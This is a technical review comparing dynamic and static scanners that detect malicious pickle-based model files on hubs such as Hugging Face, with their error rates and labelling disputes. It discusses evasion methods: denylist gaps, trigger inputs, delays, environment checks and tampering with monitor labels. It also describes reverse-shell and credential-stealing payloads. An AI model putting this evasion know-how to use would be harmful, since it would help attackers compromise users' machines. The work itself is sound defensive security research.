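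Each load becomes a list of numbers, *x*. For every system call in Linux, the list records whether the call occurred and how often. DynaHug rescales the counts so that very common calls, such as `read`, do not swamp the rest. Its classifier, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), then compares *x* with stored training examples *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

*f*(*x*) = *α*₁*k*(*x*₁, *x*) + *α*₂*k*(*x*₂, *x*) + … − *ρ*

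The function *k* measures how similar two loads are. Training determines the weights *α* and the threshold *ρ*. If *f*(*x*) is negative, the new load is not similar enough to the harmless ones, so DynaHug flags the model.

A setting called *ν* (nu) limits the share of training examples that may fall outside the boundary; at 0.01, the limit is 1%. A higher value gives a tighter boundary, which catches more attacks but also excludes more harmless models. The researchers tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 and chose the settings that worked best on a mixture of harmless and malicious models. So although DynaHug learns its boundary from harmless models alone, known attacks influenced how tight it is.

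### DynaHug's own test

Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on three tasks, each with equal numbers of harmless and malicious files. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector catches.

| Task | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 | 14 of 2,025 | 0.9963 |
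| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 | 15 of 2,004 | 0.9893 |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 | 10 of 2,017 | 0.9930 |

These scores are almost the same, but the false-positive rates are very different. In the earlier example of a hub with 40 malicious files in 100,000, the text-generation rate would produce about 49 false alarms along with about 40 correct flags, while the text-classification rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms.

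Even the false-alarm rate for text-generation models may be an underestimate. In a smaller test with 200 of the popular text-generation models, DynaHug wrongly flagged four, or 2%. At that rate, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms on the same hub. A rate of 1% or 2% would not be surprising, because the lowest value of *ν* that the researchers tried allows 1% of the training examples to fall outside the boundary. They don't explain why the larger test had so few false alarms.

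Most of the malicious files were artificial. Of the 2,025 in the text-generation test, only 25 were real malicious models. The researchers made the other 2,000 by injecting payloads into harmless models. Half of the injected files contained payloads from MalHug, a collection of malicious models found by other researchers. The other half ran harmful commands through little-known PyPI packages. The first group used only 64 payloads and the second only 20, so the test covers far fewer distinct attacks than files.

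DynaHug caught all 1,000 files with MalHug payloads and 986 of the 1,000 PyPI files. The PyPI result is the better guide to new attacks because the researchers had used MalHug payloads, but not PyPI ones, to choose the classifier's settings. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught only 44 of the PyPI files, since their denylists omit most of the packages involved.

DynaHug scored perfectly on the MalHug payloads, but some of them only print a message, so it is unclear what DynaHug detected. Printing might show up in the counts if harmless models never write to the screen while loading. But injecting a payload could also change how a file loads, and DynaHug might be detecting that change instead. The researchers could check by injecting code that does nothing into harmless models and seeing whether DynaHug flags them.

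### What the counts contribute

The researchers also retrained DynaHug with different information about the system calls to see which kinds helped. This table shows the results for text generation.

| Information given to the classifier | Harmless files flagged, of 2,025 | Malicious files missed, of 2,025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each call occurred | 0 | 339 |
| How often each call occurred | 1 | 14 |
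| Both (the default) | 1 | 14 |
| Both, with pairs of successive calls | 33 | 1 |
| All of these, with pairs labelled by process | 51 | 1 |

Checking only which calls occurred produced no false alarms but missed 17% of the malicious files. Attacks can use many of the same calls as ordinary loading, such as those that open and read files. RE-MOAT's lists avoid this problem by including file paths.

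Using call counts reduced the misses from 339 to 14. Adding the order of calls cut misses to one but raised false alarms from one to 33. Harmless programs can make the same calls in many different orders, so the classifier may have flagged some unusual but harmless orders as anomalies.

The three most useful signs of a malicious model were the counts of `clone`, `set_robust_list` and `futex`, which all involve creating or coordinating threads and processes. DynaHug may therefore respond mainly to the extra processes that a payload starts, not to what those processes do. The counts also depend on the machine. Nambiar and colleagues used a fixed container partly because strace's output varies with the hardware and software. Someone with a different setup might have to collect new traces and retrain the classifier.

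The evidence that each task needs its own profile is weak. A version trained on popular models of all kinds wrongly flagged nine of 200 harmless models, compared with four to seven for the versions trained on a single task. With so few errors, chance could account for much of the difference.

The researchers also gave the traces to language models instead of the SVM. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 12 of the 2,025 harmless files and missed 221 of the malicious ones. Llama 3.1, a much smaller model from Meta, wrongly flagged 1,337 of the harmless files. The researchers had removed many of the system calls from the traces given to both models, because Llama could not process the full logs. Newer models would probably do better.

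A learned profile can catch behaviour that nobody has thought to list. In one test, a payload checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, as a scanner's test environment often is. ModelTracer missed it because the check only opened and read files. DynaHug caught it from the additional calls. But DynaHug only labels a model "benign" or "malicious", so a reviewer has to return to the full trace to find out what the model did.

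### How ModelShield links calls to operations

ModelShield, which Ali and Case published in 2026, covers both loading and inference. A model needs input to make a prediction, so ModelShield reads any description that comes with it and generates something suitable, such as a random image, a sequence of words or a short sound. It then runs the model and labels each system call with the operation that led to it:

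1. When a program imports a framework, ModelShield replaces the framework's loading and prediction functions with wrappers. A wrapper is a function that calls the original one and returns its result, so the model works as usual.
2. Before calling the original function, the wrapper writes a tag to a table in the kernel, next to the identification number of the current thread. The tag consists of an identifier for the operation and the name of the phase.
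3. At each system call, an eBPF program in the kernel looks up the thread's number and adds its tag to the record.
4. Once the model has loaded, the wrapper also wraps the model's own functions, so that calls made during later predictions get tags too.

Frameworks often divide work among several threads, and a payload may start a new process. Each new thread or process has its own number, which is not yet in the table, so when it starts, another eBPF program copies its parent's tag to it.

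A thread pool keeps a group of threads ready and reuses them for one task after another, so a thread could still carry the tag from an earlier, unrelated task. ModelShield therefore intercepts the step at which Python assigns a task to the pool and writes a new tag before the task starts.

A new process may also make its first calls before the kernel has copied the tag. ModelShield labels those calls afterwards, using a family tree of processes and threads. If it still cannot find a call's operation, it assigns the call to the model under analysis. This way no call gets lost, and ModelShield records only the process running the model and that process's descendants.

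A tag can show that a call occurred while `torch.load` was running, but PyTorch's own code and a payload inside the pickle both run during that function and can get the same tag. ModelShield therefore has to use its attack patterns to separate them by what they do.

Ali and Case also overstate the difference from earlier tools when they write that none of those tools tracks a model's activity in new threads and processes. A trace in Nambiar and colleagues' paper includes a shell that a malicious model started as a separate process. DynaHug records such activity but does not link it to the operation that caused it.

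### Matching steps to attack patterns

ModelShield has 195 attack patterns in eight classes. The largest class, with 83 patterns, covers the theft of sensitive information. Other classes cover backdoors, remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. Ali and Case based the patterns on previously reported malicious models and known techniques, and linked them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

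Each pattern is a series of steps in a fixed order, though some steps are optional. In a pattern for stealing a private key, the process opens the key file, reads it, connects to an outside machine and sends data. ModelShield reads the record of each phase once and tracks its position in every pattern. It moves forward one place when a pattern's next step occurs and reports an attack when it reaches the end. Other calls between steps do not interrupt the match.

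Matching steps by order alone could produce false matches. A harmless model might read a system file to look up a network address and later connect to a server to download its weights, and both steps also occur in a theft. ModelShield therefore requires some steps to share a detail. For instance, the steps that open and read a file must involve the same path, and the steps that connect to a server and send data must use the same socket.

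It also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent. If a process read a 3,000-byte file and then sent 4,000 bytes, the sizes would match, because Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, makes data a third larger. If the process sent several megabytes instead, that step would not count as sending the file.

Some attacks have no fixed length. Ransomware may open, read and overwrite thousands of files, so ModelShield looks for repeated cycles of these actions across different files. To detect mining, it looks for a long exchange of messages with a server.

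Adding conditions to a pattern reduces false alarms from harmless behaviour, but the pattern can then miss variations of the attack. Ali and Case acknowledge this trade-off, which applies to any list of attack sequences.

### The reverse shell, seen in system calls

The model with the reverse shell that went undetected on Hugging Face for three days shows how this works in practice. ModelShield's trace runs through four processes:

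1. The transformers library begins to load the model, and the wrapper tags the operation as loading.
2. The process opens the supposed weights file and unpacks an archive into a temporary folder. A system library also looks up user accounts, which is routine.
3. The process reads the last 110 bytes of the unpacked data, where the malicious pickle is, and creates a new process. The new process gets its own identifier, which ModelShield links to the original load.
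4. After another new process, a command shell starts. This matches a pattern for malicious code execution.
5. The shell creates a fourth process, which opens a socket and tries to connect to an outside server. This matches a pattern for remote control.
6. The fourth process writes two short error messages, and the trace ends.

The error messages suggest the connection failed, perhaps because the attacker's server was no longer available. ModelShield flagged the model anyway, because trying to connect was enough to complete the pattern.

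In the typical reverse shell that Ali and Case describe, the process connects to the attacker, redirects its input and output to the connection, and then starts a shell. Here, however, the shell started first and made the connection itself. The remote control class also includes patterns for outbound connections in general, and one of those may have matched. Without these general patterns, ModelShield might have detected the shell but not the attempt at remote control.

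RE-MOAT would not need any of these patterns, because its list for loading PyTorch models doesn't permit starting a program or using the network. The list also omits access to the system's user accounts. The routine account lookup in the second step happened before the payload ran, apparently as part of handling the old archive layout. A harmless model in that layout might therefore trigger a false alarm in RE-MOAT, unless analysts added the lookup to the list or completed it before tracing began.

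### Listing attacks or listing normal behaviour

ModelShield's patterns are a denylist of behaviours, not of callable names. This makes them much harder to evade than PickleScan's rules, as the test on 29 attack variants showed, but ModelShield can still miss harmful behaviour that nobody has described.

To look for such gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the traces of 10,000 models that ModelShield had classified as harmless, along with a description of normal behaviour and the eight attack classes. GPT-5.5 found a scikit-learn model whose pickle ran `touch`, a command that creates an empty file or updates a file's date. The researchers confirmed the finding and added a pattern for it, bringing the total to 195.

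The payload did no real damage, but the same method could have run a more harmful program. An allowlist like RE-MOAT's for PyTorch would have flagged the payload without a new rule, because any program not on the list is a violation. But RE-MOAT has no allowlist for scikit-learn, so it could not have judged this model.

GPT-5.5 also made mistakes, such as labeling another model malicious, with high confidence, because Python had searched its library folders twice. A person therefore checks each finding before it becomes a pattern. GPT-5.5 could also have missed attacks, so a single discovery in 10,000 traces does not prove that there was nothing else to find.

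The two approaches also treat sensitive files differently. ModelShield generally reports a process for reading one only if something harmful follows, such as sending data to another machine. Ali and Case reason that frameworks sometimes read such files for innocent purposes, and the account lookup in the reverse-shell trace supports this. Because of this rule, however, ModelShield missed a malicious model that read a sensitive file and did nothing else, as a check of part of their Hugging Face scan showed.

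This rule has exceptions. Some of ModelShield's patterns end once a process reads a file with passwords or keys, and in the TensorFlow tests it reported access to a private SSH key as a finding by itself. RE-MOAT is stricter because it flags any read of a file outside the permitted locations, whether or not the process uses the contents.

The stricter rule seems better for private keys. No model needs to read one to load, and a payload may fail to send the key only because the test environment has no network. Waiting for a second step avoids false alarms for files that ordinary libraries also read, such as the list of user accounts.

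The table compares the four designs.

| Tool | Basis for a flag | Phases covered | Details used besides the call's name | What a reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | Any call on a short denylist | Loading | None | Names of the suspicious calls |
| DynaHug | Unusual counts for the task | Loading | Number of calls | A verdict |
| ModelShield | A complete attack pattern | Loading, inference | Paths, addresses, order, amounts of data | The type of attack and its steps |
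| RE-MOAT | Any action not on an allowlist | Loading, inference | Paths and other arguments | The forbidden action and its arguments |

A denylist of behaviour is easier to apply across many frameworks because the same pattern can work for more than one. Stealing a key, for example, involves similar steps in PyTorch and in XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees. Ali and Case built ModelShield to support 17 frameworks and 36 file formats, though they had to write wrappers for each framework. RE-MOAT covers three frameworks, and an analyst must study the normal behaviour of each new one. DynaHug needs a large collection of harmless models for each task.

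### Can an attacker interfere with the wrappers?

ModelShield's wrappers are inside the framework, where Digregorio and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate a monitor.

Kernel tracing resolves most of this objection. The wrappers only supply labels. The eBPF programs that record system calls run in the kernel, where ordinary code in the model's process cannot reach them. If a payload removed a wrapper, the kernel would still record the process's calls, and ModelShield would attribute them to the model under analysis.

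The labels are less secure. ModelShield matches its patterns separately for loading and inference, so a wrong phase label could put a call in the wrong record. Ali and Case assume that the attacker has no administrator access and so can't tamper with the kernel, the framework or ModelShield. They don't report testing payloads designed to interfere with the labels.

RE-MOAT has a similar weakness. Like the other tool, it observes system calls from outside the framework, using a separate tracer process, but it depends on signals from the model's own process to mark the start and end of each phase. Malicious code in that process might be able to interfere with the signals, and Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that RE-MOAT can withstand an attacker who tries to evade monitoring.

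## Error rates on the same files, and what counts as malicious

DynaHug's near-perfect scores and RE-MOAT's detection of all 31 demonstration attacks come from different collections of files, so they are weak evidence of which tool is better. The PickleBall dataset, which Kellas and colleagues published with their loader, allows a more direct comparison. The ModelShield and RE-MOAT teams have since run their own tools and several others on it, but they disagree about whether some of the files are malicious.

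### What the dataset contains

The dataset has 336 pickle-based files, of which Kellas and colleagues labelled 252 benign and 84 malicious. To find the benign files, they reviewed 400 of the most downloaded pickle models on Hugging Face and picked out 16 libraries that define their own model classes. For those libraries, they collected models with at least 100 downloads a month. Just over half of the 252 benign files come from two libraries, one for comparing sentences and one for recognising objects in images.

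Models with custom classes are a hard test for an allowlist because they need callables that a general list omits. PyTorch's restricted loader blocked 95 of the 252 benign files (38%). In the same researchers' survey of popular pickle-only repositories, it would have blocked a file in only 15% of them. False-positive rates from this dataset may therefore be higher than those on a model hub.

Of the malicious files, 82 came from Hugging Face, where ModelTracer and another detector, MalHug, had already found them. The researchers made the other two to get past scanners. Some payloads open reverse shells or read sensitive files, while others only print a greeting. Digregorio and colleagues point out that the files from Hugging Face had been public for some time, so the developers of static tools had a chance to write rules for them.

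### Two sets of results

Ali and Case ran seven tools on the dataset with its original labels. For PickleBall, a loader, a flag means it refused to load the file.

| Tool | Benign files flagged, of 252 | Malicious files missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 0 | 37 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 9 |
| PickleScan | 16 | 5 |
| PickleBall | 51 | 0 |
| ModelAudit | 91 | 2 |
| DynaHug | 252 | 0 |
| Fickling | 252 | 82 |

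ModelScan and PickleScan raised their 16 false alarms because both have denylists that include `getattr`, a Python function that looks up an attribute of an object and that benign models routinely use. ModelAudit wrongly flagged ordinary collections of weights as a known flaw and some parameter names as dangerous functions. PickleScan's misses included callables that were not on its denylist and payloads inside nested pickles.

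PickleScan had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 88%, while ModelShield reached only 72%. But a quarter of the files in this collection are malicious, whereas almost none on a hub are, so false alarms matter far more there.

Before their test, Digregorio and colleagues left out three files with payloads that work only on Windows, moved one file from the malicious group to the benign group because it contained no payload, and included one benign file that the original paper had not counted. This left 254 benign and 80 malicious files. They then repeated the count after relabelling 21 of the malicious files as benign. The counts below follow from the error rates they report.

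| Tool | Benign flagged, of 254 | Malicious missed, of 80 | Benign flagged after relabelling, of 275 | Malicious missed after relabelling, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 38 | 1 | 17 |
| ModelScan | 16 | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |
| Fickling | 96 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

Relabelling 21 files from malicious to benign changed the tools' error counts but not their decisions. PickleBall had blocked all 21, so these became false alarms. RE-MOAT had passed all 21, so they no longer counted as misses.

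### Is a printed message an attack?

Of the 21 files, 18 do little more than pass a print command to `eval`, the Python function that runs text as code. One contains a syntax error that stops it before the payload runs. Another compiles harmful code but never executes it, and the last tries to run a script that isn't in the dataset.

Digregorio and colleagues call these files harmless because their definition of an attack requires an attempt to compromise the host, and printing a line of text does nothing to it. They add that `eval` gives an attacker no new power, since pickle files can already run Python code. A label based on effects is also practical because anyone can check it by running the file, without guessing what its creator wanted.

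Kellas and colleagues define the attacker's goal as running arbitrary Python code on the victim's machine. By that definition, a file that prints a greeting through `eval` is a successful attack, and its creator could replace the greeting with a command to delete files. Any pickle can run code this way, but the creator of a benign model has no reason to use that ability to print text unrelated to the model.

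The creator's intent can also be a reason to call such a file malicious, because someone who is testing a method of attack may later use it for something worse. In the ModelTracer study, Casey and colleagues found a payload that opened a web browser and contained the comment "just to be extra sneaky, let's clean up". They concluded that its creator was probably testing a method of attack and possibly ways to hide it. They counted the file as malicious, along with others that only listed a folder's contents or printed a taunt.

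Neither approach clearly separates malicious files from benign ones. If the ability to do harm is enough to count as malicious, then `getattr` is suspect too, and a scanner that applies this standard will flag the 16 benign files above. Judging by effects isn't entirely consistent either. Ali and Case treated four payloads that wrote files with names such as `p0wn3d.txt` as harmless, but they counted a model that ran `touch` as malicious, although `touch` at most creates an empty file. The main difference is that the model had to start a new process to run `touch`, which is a separate program.

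The broader definition of "malicious" seems better for someone deciding whether to load a file. A user loses very little if a scanner rejects a model that uses `eval` to print a stranger's message, so counting those rejections as false alarms makes PickleBall look worse than it is. A hub investigating break-ins has more reason to look at reverse shells before such files.

The dispute has little effect on how the tools compare. If the 21 files are left out, RE-MOAT makes no errors on the remaining 313. ModelScan has 16 false alarms and five misses, and ModelTracer has one false alarm and 17 misses. PickleBall blocks 52 benign files, and the other two tools block 96 each, but none of these three misses an attack.

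RE-MOAT's 21 misses were partly a design choice. It can monitor writes to the screen, but its developers chose not to change its lists to flag them.

### Why ModelShield missed 37 files

Ali and Case examined each of ModelShield's misses and identified the cause.

| Cause | Files |
|---|---|
| Payload only printed a message | 16 |
| Payload needed packages that the test environment lacked | 5 |
| Payload worked only on Windows | 4 |
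| Payload wrote a file in a harmless location | 4 |
| Payload stopped because of a programming error | 2 |
| Payload needed a script that was not supplied | 2 |
| File compiled code without running it, opened a debugger, or rebuilt an array | 3 |
| File contained no payload | 1 |

They stress that none of these was a classification error, because ModelShield never observed a harmful sequence of system calls and let it pass. This distinction is useful for improving the tool, but it doesn't help a user whose machine has the missing packages or runs Windows, since those nine files were unsafe even though ModelShield didn't flag them. When the researchers installed the packages and reran the five affected files, ModelShield caught all five, which reduced its misses to 32.

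ModelShield's 37 misses and RE-MOAT's 21 are not directly comparable, because Digregorio and colleagues had installed every package the dataset needed, removed the Windows files and corrected the wrong label before their test. These differences account for most of the gap. Much of the rest comes from payloads that wrote harmless files. RE-MOAT flags any new file outside the permitted locations, whatever its name, while ModelShield looks for known attack patterns.

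### Why DynaHug flagged everything

In its developers' test, DynaHug wrongly flagged one of 2,025 text-generation models. Ali and Case found that it flagged all 336 files in the PickleBall dataset, and they attribute this to its training. The version they used was trained on the system calls of text-generation models, while the dataset includes models for images, speech and other tasks.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Nambiar and colleagues trained one version on all kinds of tasks, and it flagged only nine of 200 benign files, so a mixture of tasks doesn't necessarily make this kind of detector flag everything.

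Another result suggests that the test machine mattered too. When Ali and Case ran DynaHug on a separate group of malicious models, it gave every input the same confidence score, including a benign PyTorch model. The score formula given earlier shows how this could happen. With one of the similarity measures the developers tried, similarity falls towards zero as the difference grows. If a file is very unlike all the training examples, every similarity term is close to zero and only the threshold remains, so all such files score about −*ρ*.

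A different container, processor or set of libraries could change the system call counts enough to cause this. The result is strong evidence that a trained version of DynaHug does not transfer directly to another setup, but it doesn't show how well the method would work after retraining there.

### Why Fickling's results differ so much

The studies used different parts and versions of Fickling. Digregorio and colleagues used the mode that checks imports against an allowlist during loading. This mode stopped every malicious file but also blocked 96 of the 254 benign ones. The allowlist had let through 99% of clean files in Trail of Bits' own, easier test, but the PickleBall dataset concentrates on libraries with unusual classes.

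Nambiar and colleagues instead used Fickling's general safety check, which returns a level of suspicion. It flagged all 2,025 benign models in their test and every malicious one. The check warns about many ordinary files, so the result depends on which warnings count as a flag.

Ali and Case report the strangest result, in which Fickling caught only two malicious files but flagged every benign one. They explain that it could not read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. A failed scan could reasonably count as a flag or as a pass, but neither rule would easily produce both numbers. Ali and Case seem to have counted failed scans as misses on malicious files and as false alarms on benign ones. If so, the result mainly measures whether this version of Fickling could read the files, and gives very little evidence of how accurately it classified those it could read.

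### Why 84% of ModelTracer's alerts were false

In the study by Casey and colleagues, 84% of ModelTracer's alerts were false. ModelTracer raised no false alarms in the original PickleBall evaluation, and Digregorio and colleagues later counted one.

False alarms made up 84% of alerts, but they were raised on only 0.56% of benign files. At that rate, a test on 252 benign files would produce 1.4 false alarms on average, and about one such test in four would produce none. The later results are therefore compatible with the first one.

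Nambiar and colleagues report no false alarms from ModelTracer on 2,025 benign models, where a rate of 0.56% would predict about 11. This third result is harder to explain by chance. The original false alarms all came from the stray socket call described earlier. Whether such a call appears in a trace depends on the installed packages and on when tracing starts, so ModelTracer's false-positive rate can vary between test environments.

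### A scan of 145,000 models

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and then ran the static scanners on those 41. The table compares the results with those for the PickleBall dataset.

| Tool | Malicious files caught in the PickleBall dataset, of 84 | Malicious models caught in the hub scan, of 41 |
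|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 12 (29%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 38 (93%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 41 (100%) |

ModelShield necessarily scores 100% in the last column, because the 41 models are the ones it detected.

The choice of models also put some of the static scanners at a disadvantage. At least 31 of the 41 repositories have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and several name ModelScan or PickleScan as the target. People evidently uploaded these models to show that they could get past a scanner. Three accounts uploaded 19 of the 41, so many of the attacks are closely related. ModelScan scored 29% against people who had studied its denylist and 89% against older, well-known attacks, so its success rate against an ordinary new attack is probably somewhere in between.

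When ModelShield detected these 41 models, 35 had no recorded downloads. Hugging Face's own scanners had flagged six of the 41 and partly flagged a seventh. In September 2026, 29 of the models were still available on the site.

The researchers describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One is the reverse shell described earlier, and the other was disguised as a small add-on for adapting a model. When loaded, the fake add-on started a shell, collected the username, the list of accounts and the environment variables (where programs often keep passwords), and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanners had flagged the fake add-on but missed the reverse shell.

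By 19 August, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones. The researchers again describe two as real-world malware. One was disguised as a small language model and had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. The other was disguised as a Llama model, read the machine's command history and opened a reverse shell.

### 565 flags and eight attacks

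In a separate check, Ali and Case got a better idea of what ModelShield misses by running all four static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspecting every model that any of them flagged. The scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious. The other 557 used callables on the scanners' denylists for harmless purposes. A reviewer would have had to examine about 70 harmless models for each malicious one.

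ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their payloads could run, and the third read a sensitive file but took no further harmful action. Five out of eight is 63%, close to ModelShield's 56% on the PickleBall dataset, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%.

This time the selection favoured the static scanners. The researchers inspected only models that at least one static scanner had flagged, so together those scanners necessarily found all eight. The check cannot reveal attacks that every static scanner missed, and ModelShield may have caught some of those. It is still the most informative test of ModelShield on hub models, because the researchers did not use ModelShield's results to select the cases.

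The two methods also complement each other. The static scanners found three attacks that ModelShield missed, but they also raised 557 false alarms. In the larger scan, even ModelAudit missed three of the 41 models that ModelShield found, because it stopped responding on them.

### What the error rates would mean on a hub

RE-MOAT's scan of Hugging Face found about 30 malicious files per 100,000. The table applies the error rates from Ali and Case's test to a hub with the same proportion of malicious files.

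| Tool | False-positive rate in the test | False alarms per 100,000 files | Malicious files caught, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 6.3% | 6,300 | 27 |
| PickleScan | 6.3% | 6,300 | 28 |
| PickleBall | 20% | 20,200 | 30 |
| ModelAudit | 36% | 36,100 | 29 |
| ModelShield | 0% | 0 | 17 |

Reviewers using ModelScan would examine more than 230 harmless files for each malicious one, a precision of about 0.4%. Its precision on the PickleBall dataset was 82%.

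ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, but a tool that wrongly flags 1.2% of benign files would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. So the test rules out only rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, and a rate just below that would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms per 100,000 benign files. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the rate must be no higher than about 0.03%, and showing that would take a test of about 10,000 benign files with no errors. RE-MOAT's scan of 77,974 files was large enough. ModelShield's scan was too, but Ali and Case report only the models they confirmed as malicious, not how many flags they rejected.

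The static scanners' false-alarm rates would probably be lower on a hub. In the check of 10,000 models, the four scanners together wrongly flagged 5.6%, so ModelAudit alone cannot have wrongly flagged 36% of them. In Nambiar and colleagues' test, PickleScan and ModelScan raised no false alarms on 2,025 popular text-generation models. By the same calculation as before, that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%. Even that rate would mean 150 false alarms per 100,000 files, or about five for each malicious file.

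The number of malicious files is also uncertain, partly because it depends on what counts as malicious. The 10,000-model check found eight, or 80 per 100,000, though a count that small can easily be high or low by chance. Ali and Case describe only four of the roughly 329,000 Hugging Face models they scanned as real-world malware, which is little more than one per 100,000. If a hub wanted to find only such cases, even a scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.03% would raise about 25 false alarms for each one, in addition to its alerts about demonstrations.

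## What watching a model run does not reveal

A dynamic scanner classifies a model based on one or a few runs on a test machine. It will miss a malicious file if the harmful code never starts during those runs, or if the harm occurs somewhere the scanner doesn't monitor. In 13 of ModelShield's 37 misses on the PickleBall dataset, the payload failed on the test machine before it could do anything. Those failures were accidental, but an attacker could create some of the same conditions deliberately.

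### Inputs that the test never supplies

Many pickle payloads run as soon as the file loads, so a tester needs no input to trigger them. A payload that acts during inference needs an input, which the scanner has to make up. Ali and Case describe how ModelShield does this:

1. It reads the model's configuration files for details such as the type of model, the image size or the size of the vocabulary.
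2. If these are missing or incomplete, it uses a default for the framework, such as a row of numbers for XGBoost.
3. It can also look for clues in the folder's name. The word "whisper", the name of a family of speech recognition models, suggests audio.
4. It generates a random input of the right type and shape, and runs the model on it.

An ordinary image classifier performs much the same operations whatever the picture shows, so a random image is enough to exercise them. Malicious code, however, can be written to run only on certain inputs. If a payload runs only when the input contains a particular three-word phrase, and the scanner picks words at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that the phrase starts at any given position is one in 125 trillion. Realistic test sentences would improve the odds for common phrases, but no tester can try every input.

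A loaded model may also have several functions that a user could call. ModelShield wraps the functions it finds so that it can label their system calls, but this does not run them. For TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for fast inference, ModelShield by default loads the model without running a prediction.

Skipping inference altogether leaves a larger gap. Ali and Case classify 19 of the 41 malicious models from their hub scan as acting in the execution phase, after loading. In some of them, the pickle returned a function that caused harm only when called. That count may be too high, because it includes the reverse shell, which started while the transformers library was still loading the model. Even so, DynaHug and RE-MOAT's survey of Hugging Face would probably have missed some of these payloads, because neither went beyond loading.

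### Delays, dates and checks of the environment

A payload may wait for a certain date, or for some time to pass, before it runs. It may also check for signs of a test environment and do nothing if it finds them. ModelShield examines a model for at most 300 seconds, so a payload with a longer delay would not run during the test.

Ordinary malware often resists analysis in this way. Digregorio and colleagues acknowledge that RE-MOAT has no countermeasures, and they do not claim that it would withstand deliberate evasion. They say the omission reflects current attacks, because they know of no model files in circulation that resist dynamic analysis.

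This is a fair defence of a research prototype, but it gives little assurance about the future. A file that did nothing malicious during a scan would not be among the 23 that RE-MOAT flagged, so the lack of known examples is partly what we would expect if evasion worked. Attackers have also had little reason to evade dynamic scanning, because the scanners on Hugging Face mostly read files without running them. Many of the models that ModelShield caught had names that mentioned bypassing a static scanner. If hubs adopted dynamic scanning, attackers would have a reason to evade it.

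The most direct evidence comes from an appendix by Nambiar and colleagues, who built four malicious models with more advanced payloads. One checked for debuggers and virtual machines, one worked in stages, one disguised its code and one delayed its action. DynaHug detected all four, although its developers had assumed an attacker who does not resist debugging. ModelTracer missed only the one that checked for debuggers and virtual machines. Fickling flagged all four because of an unfamiliar import, and PickleScan and ModelScan missed them all.

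A plausible explanation for DynaHug's success is that resisting analysis requires extra actions, such as the file reads in the environment check. RE-MOAT's list for loading PyTorch models would also flag such a check if it read files outside the permitted folders.

A delay is harder to notice because checking the time is an ordinary action that the same list permits. Nambiar and colleagues don't report how long their payload waited, or whether it acted before the trace ended. DynaHug may therefore have detected what followed the delay rather than the delay itself. All four models also used the same little-known Python package, so they may have shared other calls that led to their detection. The test shows that resistance to analysis can make a payload detectable, but four related files aren't enough to establish how often it would.

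Monitoring a model in everyday use would remove the need to guess the trigger, because the real input or date would eventually set off the payload while the monitor was running. The monitor would need a faster tracer than RE-MOAT's, and it would have to block the first forbidden action, because only logging it would not protect the user.

### Missing packages and other operating systems

A payload that needs a missing package usually fails with an error before it does any harm. The packages missing from ModelShield's test environment included requests, which programs use to fetch web pages, and Pillow, a library for handling images. Many people who load models have both installed.

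Ali and Case could not build a separate environment for every model, because this would have taken too much time and storage and many models come without a list of the packages they need. They prepared five environments, each for a major framework or a group of related ones. These environments cover the frameworks used by 99.8% of the models they scanned, but some of those models may still have lacked packages they needed.

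Missing packages also left about 12% of RE-MOAT's Hugging Face collection without a verdict. Digregorio and colleagues suggest that a scanner could detect which packages a model needs and install them automatically in an isolated environment. The environment would have to be isolated because a package that a malicious file requires may also be malicious.

Some files load only with a certain version of a framework or Python. The researchers chose the right versions by hand for their tests of known flaws. A larger system could choose the version based on the file's description, or try another version after an error.

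Both tools run only on Linux, where a payload written for Windows normally fails. Digregorio and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to Linux's wide use in machine learning. TensorFlow, for example, has not supported graphics cards directly on Windows since version 2.10. The defence is weaker for people who run language models on home computers. Adding a Windows test machine would help, but RE-MOAT would need a new tracer and a new mapping from system calls to actions.

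A static scanner has neither problem, because it only has to read the names of the functions and packages.

### Files that crash the loader

A malformed file may crash the framework before its payload starts, as happened with two of the three malicious models that ModelShield missed in the check of 10,000. ModelShield runs each model in a separate process and continuously collects its records from outside, so the records made before a crash survive, but they can't show what the payload would have done.

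A crash during a dynamic scan should count as an inconclusive result. If a file crashes every version of the framework, its payload can't hurt anyone, but a file that crashes only the scanner's version may load normally in the user's. Ali and Case also warn of files that exploit flaws in a loader's compiled code. Such a file may crash in the scanner without leaving a recognisable series of system calls, but might take control of the process on the version the attacker targeted. Any harm to the host would then produce system calls, but only a test with that version would reveal them.

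### Harm within the permitted actions

A payload can also do harm while being monitored without breaking any rule. The actions that RE-MOAT permits while PyTorch loads a model, such as reading the model's folder and printing text, can't send a private key to an attacker. But a model could still use up the machine's memory or keep its processor busy while taking only permitted actions.

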